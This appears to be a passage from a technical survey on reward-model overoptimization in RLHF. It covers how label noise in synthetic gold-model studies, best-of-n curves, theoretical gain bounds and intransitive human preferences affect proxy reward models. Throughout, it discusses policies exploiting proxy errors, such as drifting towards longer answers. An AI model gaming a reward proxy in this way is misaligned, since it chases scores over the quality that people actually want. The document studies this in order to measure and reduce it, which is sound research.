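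A proxy may not be able to learn small differences in gold score. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, ordinary DPO barely widened the reward gaps on tied pairs even during training, so the labels on those pairs seem to have acted much like random ones. But the gold scores came from BLEURT, which compares each translation with a reference translation that the trained model doesn't see. A proxy that reads the same text as its gold model, and is built in a similar way, has a better chance of learning small differences.

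Human labels are much less consistent on close pairs. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model at T = 1, the closest half of the pairs produces about 65% of all disagreement. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest reward gaps, compared with more than half in the fifth with the largest. Its agreement with the original human labels rose from less than 50% to 83% between those two groups. The reward model had trained on the same human labels, which probably exaggerates the difference in agreement.

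Discarding close pairs removes this source of disagreement, so the remaining data is cleaner than ordinary human data. But it also removes comparisons that matter for optimization. With normally distributed scores, the best two of 1,000 responses differ by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. A proxy trained without such pairs has easier labels to learn, but best-of-n still relies on it to choose between close responses.

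## Experiments that vary only the label noise

Researchers can test whether error-free labels make overoptimization look milder than it is by training proxies on the same responses, scored by the same gold model, and changing only the labels. Several teams have done this, and all found that noisier labels led to worse gold scores. It is much less clear whether noise only wastes some of the labels or makes the proxy easier to exploit in a way that more labels would not fix.

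### With and without 25% flips

Coste and colleagues had a 1.4-billion-parameter policy write two responses to each of 46,000 prompts and scored them with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They made two training sets from the scores, one with argmax labels and one with 25% of those labels flipped at random. On each set they trained five 44-million-parameter proxies, differing only in random seed. They also ran parts of the experiment with proxies of 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies with best-of-n, up to n = 12,500 (a KL divergence of about 8.4), and with 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

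With clean labels, overoptimization under best-of-n was hard to see, and only some of the five proxies over-optimized. When Coste and colleagues tried to reproduce Gao and colleagues' curves, they used the flipped labels "to highlight overoptimization", which they had found difficult to observe at the values of n they could run. They add that this agrees with Dubois and colleagues' tests of label noise. The result is probably the most direct evidence that argmax labels can understate overoptimization. A team with the same models and computing resources but only clean labels might have concluded that best-of-12,500 was fairly safe.

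Coste and colleagues mainly wanted to test ensembles, which combine the scores of all five proxies, but their comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much label noise lowers the gold score. With clean labels, the best ensemble's final gold score was about 30% higher than the average single proxy's. With flipped labels, it was about 75% higher. If we assume that flipping labels did not help the ensemble, the average single proxy's final gold score with flipped labels was at most 1.3/1.75, or about 74%, of its score with clean labels, so the flips lowered it by at least about a quarter. The final score is measured at n = 12,500, so the drop could come from a lower peak, a steeper fall after the peak, or both.

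The ensemble results also suggest what kind of error label noise creates. Under best-of-n, averaging the five proxies' scores led to overoptimization only when the labels were noisy, while taking the lowest score never did. If all five proxies had learned the same mistake from the same wrong labels, the lowest score would have been too high as well. The harmful errors therefore seem to differ between proxies, and some are large enough to distort the average. Consistent with this, the noisy proxies' scores differed from one another much more from the start of reinforcement learning.

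In reinforcement learning, label noise also changed how large a KL penalty the policy needed. For the averaged ensemble, the best penalty of those tried was 0.01 with clean labels and 0.1 with flipped ones. For single proxies, the best penalty was 0.01 in both cases, but that penalty did not prevent overoptimization with flipped labels. Preventing it took a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

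Two choices by Coste and colleagues may have made noise look more harmful than it would be with human labels. They justify the 25% rate by citing agreement of 60 to 75% between human raters. If raters err independently and equally often on every pair, that agreement implies error rates of 15 to 28%, so 25% is near the top of the range. The researchers also trained each proxy for five passes over the data, which gives a network several chances to memorize a wrong label.

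### Similar results with other models

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, 2-billion-parameter proxies and 20,000 pairs. They also saw worse overoptimization when they flipped 25% of the labels.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, used reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. With clean labels the gold score rose throughout training, but with 30% of labels flipped it declined towards the end. The policy also moved further from its starting point in the noisy run, so part of the decline may come from more optimization rather than from a proxy that is worse at any given distance. The extra distance is a little surprising, because uniform flips should shrink a well-fitted proxy's score gaps, which would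 make a KL penalty effectively stronger and keep the policy closer to its starting point.

Like Coste and colleagues, *InfoRM* (2024) makes one dataset with 25% of the labels flipped and one with no flips, for proxy reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, it compares the final gold scores of its training methods on the noisy set. Label noise of 15% also lowered the gold scores in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*.

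These results agree, but they are less independent than they look. All five papers propose a way to prevent overoptimization, and label noise helps demonstrate it by making the problem large enough to fix. The researchers therefore had little reason to look for the lowest noise level at which the curve changes.

### Six noise levels

Sun and colleagues varied the noise more finely. They sampled 40,000 labels at each of six temperatures, with error rates from 5% to 38%, and measured how much best-of-500 improved the gold score. They repeated this for six language models, two sets of prompts and five random seeds. The proxies were small three-layer networks whose input was a numerical summary of each prompt and response, so each trained in minutes.

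The gain in gold score shrank as the error rate rose. Sun and colleagues plot the gains at each level but do not list the values. They also compare two kinds of proxy under this noise, the usual Bradley–Terry reward model and a classifier that predicts from a response alone whether it won its comparison. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, the classifier's performance fell less, and it did better than the Bradley–Terry model.

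A researcher who tested both methods only on argmax labels would have recommended the Bradley–Terry model, which was the worse choice at the error rates usually estimated for crowdsourced labels. Using clean labels in a synthetic study can therefore change which method looks best, as well as how severe overoptimization looks.

For normally distributed gold scores with a variance of one, the six temperatures would give flip rates of about 4%, 8%, 12%, 27%, 33% and 37%. The widest gap, between the third and fourth levels, is inconvenient because it contains the error rate of about 17% implied by the experts who compared research reports.

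A larger limitation is that Sun and colleagues used a single value of n. Gao and colleagues' formula for the gold score under best-of-n is

$$R(d) = \alpha d - \beta d^2, \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty). Take one proxy with $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.10$, and another with $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.231$. Both reach a gold score of 1.08 at n = 500. At n = 12,500, the first has climbed to 1.19 and is still rising, while the second is past its peak and has fallen to 0.96. An experiment that stops at n = 500 can't distinguish the two.

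### Up to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 responses to each with a 4-billion-parameter model, and split each prompt's responses into 300 separate pairs. Sampling changed about a third of the 70-billion-parameter gold model's labels. The noisy and noiseless proxies started from the same weights, were trained on the same pairs in the same order, and were tested on the same 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

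They also proved a limit on how much any policy can gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$:

$$\text{gain in gold score} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, which the proof assumes to be normally distributed, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit is the smaller of two quantities, and the proof derives each separately:

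- **Divergence.** The initial policy chooses responses without any knowledge of their gold scores. Changing its choices by a divergence of $K$ can raise the average of a normally distributed score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
- **Data.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best a policy can do is pick the top response among the roughly $2pM$ that appear in the data and suit the prompt. The best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

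Neither argument depends on the labels being correct, so the same upper limit applies to argmax and sampled labels. It would also apply to labels assigned by coin toss, from which the proxy can learn nothing about the gold reward, so the shared limit is not evidence that label noise is harmless.

The other half of the theorem gives a policy's guaranteed gain, where the noise does matter. The proof compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. Argmax labels then give the exact ranking. With sampled labels, the proof ranks each response by its share of wins and shows that the loss from ranking mistakes vanishes as $M$ grows. With enough data, gains grow like $\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$ for both kinds of label.

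The theorem gives no useful estimate of how much loss the noise causes at the size of any real dataset. Its proof caps the loss from ranking mistakes with an explicit formula, but at $M$ = 300,000, with a ratio of noise to score spread that fits the observed flip rate, the cap is more than 1,000 standard deviations of the gold score. The real loss must be far smaller, since gold scores rarely vary by more than a few standard deviations.

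In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues found the best n for each proxy and fitted the peak gold gain with the formula $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, for values of $M$ from 600 to 300,000. They repeated the fits with a second method, tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. The R² values were:

| Proxy | Optimization | Argmax labels | Sampled labels |
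|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 0.6 billion | tilting | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | best-of-n | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 1.7 billion | tilting | 0.989 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | best-of-n | 0.972 | not tested |
| 4 billion | tilting | 0.970 | not tested |

The formula still describes the noisy results well, though for the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fits them slightly better. But R² measures only how closely the points follow a curve. Because Aouad and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ afresh for each row, noise could halve every gain without changing R², and they do not list the fitted values. An appendix plots the full best-of-n curves for the smallest proxy, with both kinds of label, at 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons. This experiment is the best suited to measuring how noise affects overoptimization, but they publish no numbers for how far noise lowers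 the peak or whether the peak comes earlier.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

Other experiments flip labels in existing preference datasets and measure the reward model's accuracy, without optimizing against it. Noise often looks almost harmless in these experiments. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) finds that reward models' performance barely changes until 30 to 40% of the labels are flipped. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), flipping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

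Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted labels in HelpSteer2 at random. Their reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with 25% noise and to 75.7% with 50% noise. At 100% noise the accuracy was 53.2%, close to chance, so the noise evidently replaces labels with random ones rather than reversing them. Some of the random labels will be correct by luck, so the noise rates are not the rates at which labels were flipped.

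Zhang and colleagues found larger losses on some data. They flipped 20% or 40% of the training labels in three datasets and measured the accuracy of an ordinary reward model:

| Training data | Test data | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
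| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

Performance dropped most with Skywork, the most carefully curated of the three datasets. HH-RLHF already contains many doubtful labels, so the added flips hurt its reward model less. Gold labels are cleaner than any of these, so adding flips to them may cause a larger drop than adding the same flips to human data.

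Even a small drop in accuracy can matter under optimization. Suppose the proxy wrongly gives one response in 1,000 an extremely high score. Such responses appear in about 0.2% of random pairs, so accuracy barely changes. But best-of-1,000 sampling will draw at least one of them on about 63% of prompts, and will select one whenever it does. Measures taken on ordinary pairs can therefore miss the errors that optimization exploits. For example, among the proxies Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss didn't over-optimize, while some with lower losses did.

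### Fewer labels or a different curve?

Label noise could damage a proxy in two ways. It might only reduce the effective number of labels, so that a proxy trained on 40,000 noisy labels behaves like one trained on 10,000 clean ones at every value of n. Or it might change the shape of the gold curve, for example by making the fall after the peak steeper than it would be with any number of clean labels.

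If noise only reduces the number of useful labels, Aouad and colleagues' limit suggests roughly how the best n should change. They recommend a KL divergence of about $\log(pM)$, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to $\log n - 1$, so the best n should grow in proportion to the number of useful labels. The table combines this with the earlier formula for how much uniform flips increase the number of labels needed, $1/(1-2e)^2$. It assumes 300,000 comparisons, a peak that follows the upper limit, and a value of $p$ between 0.001 and 1.

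| Flip rate | Clean labels that 100 noisy ones are worth | Peak comes earlier by (KL) | Peak gold gain falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 0.4 | 2–4% |
| 25% | 25 | 1.4 | 5–11% |
| 40% | 4 | 3.2 | 13–29% |

On this account, flipping 25% of the labels divides the best n by four but hardly lowers the peak, because the gain grows slowly with the amount of data. Coste and colleagues saw a larger loss, but this isn't necessarily a contradiction, because they measured it at n = 12,500, which may be well past the peak for a noisy proxy.

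Some results fit this account well. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that added noise does more harm when the noise rate is already high. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Their models still beat the starting model more than half the time with 45% noise, as expected if a large dataset still held some usable signal. The formula for the value of a label has the same pattern. Going from 10% to 20% flips divides the value by 1.8, going from 30% to 40% divides it by 4, and at 50% the value is zero. Zhang and colleagues' late decline fits too, since a proxy trained on less data should also peak earlier.

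Theory is mostly compatible with it. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study the regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the proxy's favourite response over the best one. They prove that

$$\text{regret} \le c\,\left(\text{squared error of the proxy}\right)^{1/(3-2a)}$$

where $a$ runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when the best response is a clear winner on more prompts. If the squared error is 0.001, the bound is proportional to 0.1 when $a = 0$, and to 0.03 when $a = 0.5$. In their simulations, too, regret rose with the share of ambiguous labels. At first sight this favours a different curve, because no fixed number of extra labels can make up for a change in the exponent. But $a$ depends on how often the gap between the best response and its rivals is close to zero. Raising the temperature from one positive value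 to another brings all the preference probabilities nearer to 50% without changing that exponent. It changes only the constants, much as losing a fixed share of the labels would.

Gao, Alon and Metzler discarded every pair on which the gold scores implied less than 80% confidence. This removed more than half of the data but improved the results for Bradley–Terry noise and for normally distributed noise added to the scores. Lost information doesn't easily explain the improvement, because discarding labels that were merely uninformative should not have helped an ideal learner. Their model seems to have learned something harmful from the noisy labels. However, filtering also changes which pairs remain, and pairs with widely separated scores may be better training material even when every label is right. Filtering did not help with uniform flips, since it removed the same proportion of right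 and wrong labels. A stronger KL penalty and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) did not help with any kind of noise.

*Aligning to Illusions* suggests that a reward model trained on noisy labels might learn a harmful preference for longer responses. The correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped. The two figures use different kinds of correlation, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, labels swapped half the time carry no information about quality, and the reward model trained on them ranked responses partly by length instead of at random. Optimizing a policy against this proxy would push it consistently towards longer answers. However, a proxy trained on very few clean labels might have the same bias, so the two would need to be compared to determine whether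 noise is the cause.

In the same experiments, label noise shrank the average gap between the proxy's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The gap halved at 16% swapped labels for a smaller model and at 33% for a 2-billion-parameter one. This shrinkage isn't in itself a sign of damage, because swapping makes each label less predictable. When preferences are weak, even a perfectly fitted proxy should have half its original gaps at 25% swapped labels.

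### Reading the published curves

If label noise only reduces the effective number of labels, the published curves for argmax labels remain usable. A developer with 40,000 human comparisons and an error rate of 25% would use the curve for 10,000 clean comparisons and stop optimizing earlier. Gao and colleagues published results for several dataset sizes, so this correction requires only an estimate of the error rate.

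If noise changes the shape of the curves, no such correction exists. The published curves would understate the fall after the peak at every dataset size, and researchers would have to rerun the experiments with realistic noise.

When label errors are independent and the proxy is trained for a single pass through the data, it seems better to assume by default that noise has the same effect as losing labels. This assumption is weaker for proxies trained for several passes, because they can memorize individual mistakes, and it fails when most labels for some recognizable kind of pair are wrong.

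A direct test would fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the gold curves of proxies trained on different numbers of clean labels, then plot $\alpha$ against $\beta$ to trace a line. If noise only wastes labels, the values for noisy proxies should fall on the same line, at a point corresponding to fewer labels. If they fall elsewhere, noise has changed the shape of the curve. The test would take little work because Aouad and colleagues already have suitable curves for clean and noisy labels at four dataset sizes.

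## Transitive scores and intransitive raters

Noise changes how often gold labels are wrong, but the labels still come from one score per response. Under the argmax rule, these labels can never form a cycle, although human raters' labels can. If A beats B and B beats C, A has a higher score than C and must beat it. This holds for longer chains and any gold model, unless the researcher settles exact ties by coin toss.

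### Cycles in sampled labels

Sampled labels can form cycles because the researcher draws each one separately. At T = 1, A beats B with probability 0.574, B beats C with probability 0.802, and C beats A with probability 0.154. All three happen 7.1% of the time. The opposite cycle, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, also has a probability of 7.1%, so a cycle appears about 14% of the time. For random triples of responses whose gold scores have a variance of one, the average is about 15%, compared with 25% for coin-toss labels.

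The two directions are equally likely for any three scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one response beats another are $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap. Dividing the probability of one cycle by the probability of the other gives

$$\frac{P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ C)\,P(C\succ A)}{P(B\succ A)\,P(C\succ B)\,P(A\succ C)} = e^{(r_A-r_B)/T}\,e^{(r_B-r_C)/T}\,e^{(r_C-r_A)/T} = e^0 = 1$$

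Every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores cancel. If a researcher collected many labels on each pair and found one direction around the cycle clearly more common than the other, no set of Bradley–Terry scores could explain the data. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) states the condition in terms of log-odds, which must sum to zero around every triple, and any remainder is a cyclic component.

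Preferences can have a cyclic component even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose human raters' log-odds are 0.3 higher than the gold scores imply for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. Most raters still prefer A to B (65%), B to C (85%) and A to C (80%). With one label per pair, the chance that the three labels form a cycle rises only from 14.2% to 15.2%, but one direction is now about 2.5 times as common as the other. Comparing the directions of cycles is therefore a better way to detect intransitivity than counting them. Detecting a component of this size at two standard errors would take about 90 labels on each of the three pairs. Ordinary preference datasets use each response only once, so they contain no triples to check.

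A difference in how often the two cycle directions occur doesn't prove that the underlying order is intransitive, either. With argmax labels and 25% uniform flips, the cycle that needs one flip occurs 14% of the time and the cycle that needs two occurs 5% of the time, although the gold model's order is transitive.

### Why human preferences might cycle

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) showed how one person's choices can cycle. He offered people pairs of gambles in which the larger prize came with a lower chance of winning. Some took the larger prize when the odds were close, but the better odds when they were far apart.

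Something similar could happen with chatbot responses. Suppose a rater compares a short, a medium and a long answer, where longer answers are more complete and shorter ones are easier to read. The rater might choose the more readable answer when the difference in completeness is small, but the more complete answer when the difference is large. Short then beats medium, medium beats long, and long beats short.

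A group can also have cyclic preferences when none of its members do, as the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three raters, which looks like this with the three answers above:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | long | short | medium |
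| 2 | medium | long | short |
| 3 | short | medium | long |

Two of the three raters prefer short to medium, two prefer medium to long, and two prefer long to short. A balanced cycle among transitive raters can't be stronger, because a single ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps.

Raters may rank responses differently because they are judging different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking each annotator the same question twice wouldn't reveal this, because each may be consistent. These differences follow a pattern, unlike the random personal biases that Sun and colleagues assume, so they may not cancel out.

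*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. It also proves that, with three or more raters, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This doesn't show that cycles are common, because a single cycle among thousands of responses is enough to satisfy the result, which also depends on the paper's model of how rankings vary between people. Even if three raters ranked three responses at random, their majority votes would cycle only one time in 18.

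### Noise around transitive preferences

Psychologists have long argued about whether people are really intransitive. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argue that many apparent cycles are just variable choices by people whose preferences are transitive. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object to an index that labels people intransitive without any model of how choices vary. They reclassify the participants using two probabilistic standards:

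- **Random preference.** Each choice comes from a complete, transitive ranking, but the ranking may differ from one choice to the next.
- **Weak stochastic transitivity.** If someone chooses A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, they also choose A over C more than half the time.

*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, a review that draws on Regenwetter's work, concludes that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce.

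This defends human rationality well but reward models only partly. The three raters in the table meet the random-preference standard, since every choice comes from a transitive ranking, yet together they violate weak stochastic transitivity. The pooled labels used to train a proxy therefore contain a real cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes the same effect in a single language model, whose choices can cycle because they mix several orderings. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter than either standard because it also fixes how large each majority must be.

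### Measured cycle rates

Nobody seems to have published how often people's preferences cycle among language-model responses to the same prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers in *LFQA-HP-1M* but reported cycle rates only for AI judges.

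The closest human figures come from a different kind of material, search results. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) combined crowdworkers' votes on pairs of results and found that 96% of triples without ties were transitive; an earlier study had found 99%. When workers could also declare ties, the figure fell to 75%, largely because two results that both tied with a third often didn't tie with each other.

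*Carrot and Stick* (2024) examined people's rankings of types of sushi. In the subset it tested, the majority preferences were transitive for every triple. But a Bradley–Terry score also requires the majority preferring A to C to be larger than both the majority preferring A to B and the majority preferring B to C, and 31% of triples failed this test. Some of the failures may be due to sampling error.

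*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. When one model had beaten a second and the second had beaten a third, the fitted Bradley–Terry ranking placed all three in that order 77% of the time. The other 23% may include cases without a cycle, since the ranking can also reverse a narrow majority between two models.

AI judges are much better studied. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used four models to compare summaries of the same document. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges on four trios of chatbots. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses.

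| Source | Judge | Cases that violate transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | four models, judging coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| Xu, Ruis and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu, Ruis and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.6% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.8% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
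| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cyclic triples is close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences flipped when the two answers swapped places. Noise alone could produce rates as high as the others, since Bradley–Terry sampling at T = 1 makes about 15% of triples cyclic even when the underlying preferences are transitive.

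Other evidence suggests that most of these cycles are noise. Gupta and Kumar found them concentrated in a minority of documents, typically those whose summaries differed only slightly in quality. Reversing judgments to remove the cycles didn't reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites work in which ties drove 85–90% of transitivity violations. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer cycles in the more capable of 20 models (correlation -0.67), although this partly reflects weaker models' bias towards one position.

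Some published rates aren't comparable with these. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a violation when A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports non-transitivity of 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of responses that belong to any group connected by cycles. If 14 responses are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, all 14 belong to such a group and the measure is 100%, while only 3.3% of the triples are cyclic. When Yu and colleagues filtered out the preferences responsible for the cycles and retrained a judge on the rest, its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

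### What a cycle does to the proxy

Suppose the majority's preferences form a cycle in which short answers beat medium ones, medium answers beat long ones, and long answers beat short ones, each two thirds of the time. A proxy that gives each response one score must get at least one of these pairs wrong, however many labels it trains on. If the three lengths are equally common, the best fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss on pairs of different lengths can't fall below 0.693, while a model that could represent the true probabilities would reach 0.637.

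When the answers aren't equally common, the best-fitting scores depend on the mix. Let $\pi$ be the distribution from which both responses in each training pair come. Munos and colleagues show that the slope of the proxy's average log-likelihood with respect to the score of a response $z$ is proportional to

$$\pi(z)\left[P(z \succ \pi) - P_{\text{BT}}(z \succ \pi)\right]$$

where $P(z \succ \pi)$ is the true probability that $z$ beats a response drawn from $\pi$, and $P_{\text{BT}}(z \succ \pi)$ is the proxy's prediction. At the best fit the slope is zero, so the proxy predicts each response's average win rate correctly even if it gets individual pairs wrong. But an average win rate depends on the opponents. Munos and colleagues prove that if the best-fitting scores fail to reproduce the true preferences, some other distribution over the same responses leads to different score gaps.

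For the cycle above, two different mixes give these scores:

| Training responses | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% long, 10% short, 10% medium | -0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 80% medium, 10% short, 10% long | 0.48 | 0 | -0.48 |

In the first row, most opponents are long, so medium answers win often and short ones lose often. The proxy predicts that a medium answer beats a short one 72% of the time, but the true rate is 33%. In the second row, most opponents are medium, so short answers rank highest. Both proxies fit their training distributions as well as any set of scores can.

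This matters because optimization changes what the policy writes. Suppose the initial policy mostly writes long answers, and the researcher trains the proxy in the first row on them. Optimization first improves the policy by pushing it towards medium answers, which people prefer to long ones. Once the policy mostly writes medium answers, people would prefer short ones, but the proxy ranks those last. A new proxy trained on fresh comparisons would favour short answers, and a third would lead back to long ones. The original proxy stops being useful for improving the policy even though it had enough data and was trained correctly.

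Labels sampled from gold scores can't reproduce this failure. The gold scores divided by the temperature match every preference probability exactly, so with enough data the best-fitting score gaps are the same for any mix of the same responses. With uniform label flips, the sizes of the gaps depend on the mix, but the order stays correct. A proxy in a synthetic study can still get worse as the policy moves, but only because of limited data, limited capacity or imperfect training.

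### How much difference it probably makes

If preferences cycle, no single number measures true quality, so a researcher has to choose an opponent and measure win rates against it. Against the initial policy in the example, medium answers win 62% of the time, long ones 50% and short ones 38%. The first proxy ranks them in the same order. A perfectly fitted proxy ranks responses by their win rate against the distribution that supplied its training pairs, so best-of-n would still pick the response with the highest win rate against the initial policy. Intransitivity would cause visible harm only in comparisons with a different opponent, such as a newer model or the human-written summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used.

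The largest human dataset shows little sign of cycles. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that a single score per model misjudges some probabilities. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beats the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted, perhaps because people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. But preference models that can represent cycles reduced the loss on new votes by at most 0.02%, and did worse than ordinary scores on unseen pairs of models.

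Those scores average over many prompts, which could hide cycles within a single prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found this pattern with GPT-4-Turbo, whose preferences cycled on 4–8% of instructions but never between whole models once the researchers had shown it each pair in both orders. Bakshi and colleagues also warn that their result may not carry over to reward models, which score one answer to one prompt. They found that raters in Stiennon and colleagues' data were 1.17 times as decisive on pairs of summaries from the same policy, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

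On this evidence, intransitivity is probably a much smaller problem for a proxy than ordinary label noise. Cycles seem to be rare where people share a standard, and they occur mostly among close responses, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. The effect could be larger on prompts where raters disagree because of their values, or when optimization changes the style of every answer, such as when a policy drifts towards longer answers. Nobody appears to have measured the effect in either case.

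Some researchers create cycles deliberately, though not to study overoptimization. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds them from UltraFeedback, which rates each response for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. It finds three responses where A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty, and treats each comparison as a preference. The resulting datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, test a model that represents each response by several numbers instead of one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends this kind of model by separating the transitive part of a preference from the cyclic part. Developers of ordinary reward models tend to reduce cycles instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes correcting or down-weighting labels that form cycles and contradict a reward model checked against human judgments.

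A researcher could include cycles in a synthetic study of overoptimization with little extra work, by labeling each pair with a gold model picked at random from at least three with different criteria. Averaging the models' scores, as Wang and colleagues do with two, wouldn't work, because the average is itself a single score. Picking between two models with equal probability wouldn't work either. If both use Bradley–Terry sampling at the same temperature, the majority preference always follows the sum of their scores, so it can't cycle. With three or more models it can, and the researcher could test whether a proxy trained on the initial policy's responses still ranks the optimized policy's responses correctly.

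## Whether the proxy can represent the gold scores

Gold labels avoid the preference cycles that no set of scores can represent, but a particular proxy might still be unable to reproduce those labels. A learning target is realizable if some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces it exactly. For a proxy reward model, gold labels are realizable only if the training loss fits the way the researcher made the labels and the network can compute the gold score from the text.

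### Matching the loss to the labels

The usual loss assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Sampled labels do, because the researcher uses the same formula to sample the labels and to compute the loss. Statisticians call such a model well specified.

No finite scores minimize the loss on argmax labels, so strictly speaking, the labels don't fit it. The mismatch is mild, though, because multiplying the gold scores by a large enough constant brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero while keeping them in the right order.

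Uniform flips don't fit either. With 25% flips, the best scores for A, B and C have an average loss of 0.575, compared with 0.562 for a model that could predict 75% on every pair. The mismatch is even smaller if the researcher instead adds normally distributed noise to the gold scores. After rescaling, the preference probabilities differ from Bradley–Terry probabilities by less than one percentage point.

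With plenty of labels, none of these rules would cause a proxy to learn the wrong order of the responses. Human raters could depart from the loss's assumptions in more harmful ways.

### Preference models that label their own training data

Knox and colleagues tested preference models first on labels that fit them perfectly and then on human labels. In their task, a delivery van drives around a grid, earning 50 points for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. Each label compares two short stretches of driving. The standard preference model applies the logistic function to the difference in total reward. Their alternative uses regret, or how far the driving falls short of the best possible.

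The total reward and regret models can produce opposite preferences. Suppose one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The total reward model ranks the first car higher because it has lost nothing so far, while the regret model ranks the second higher.

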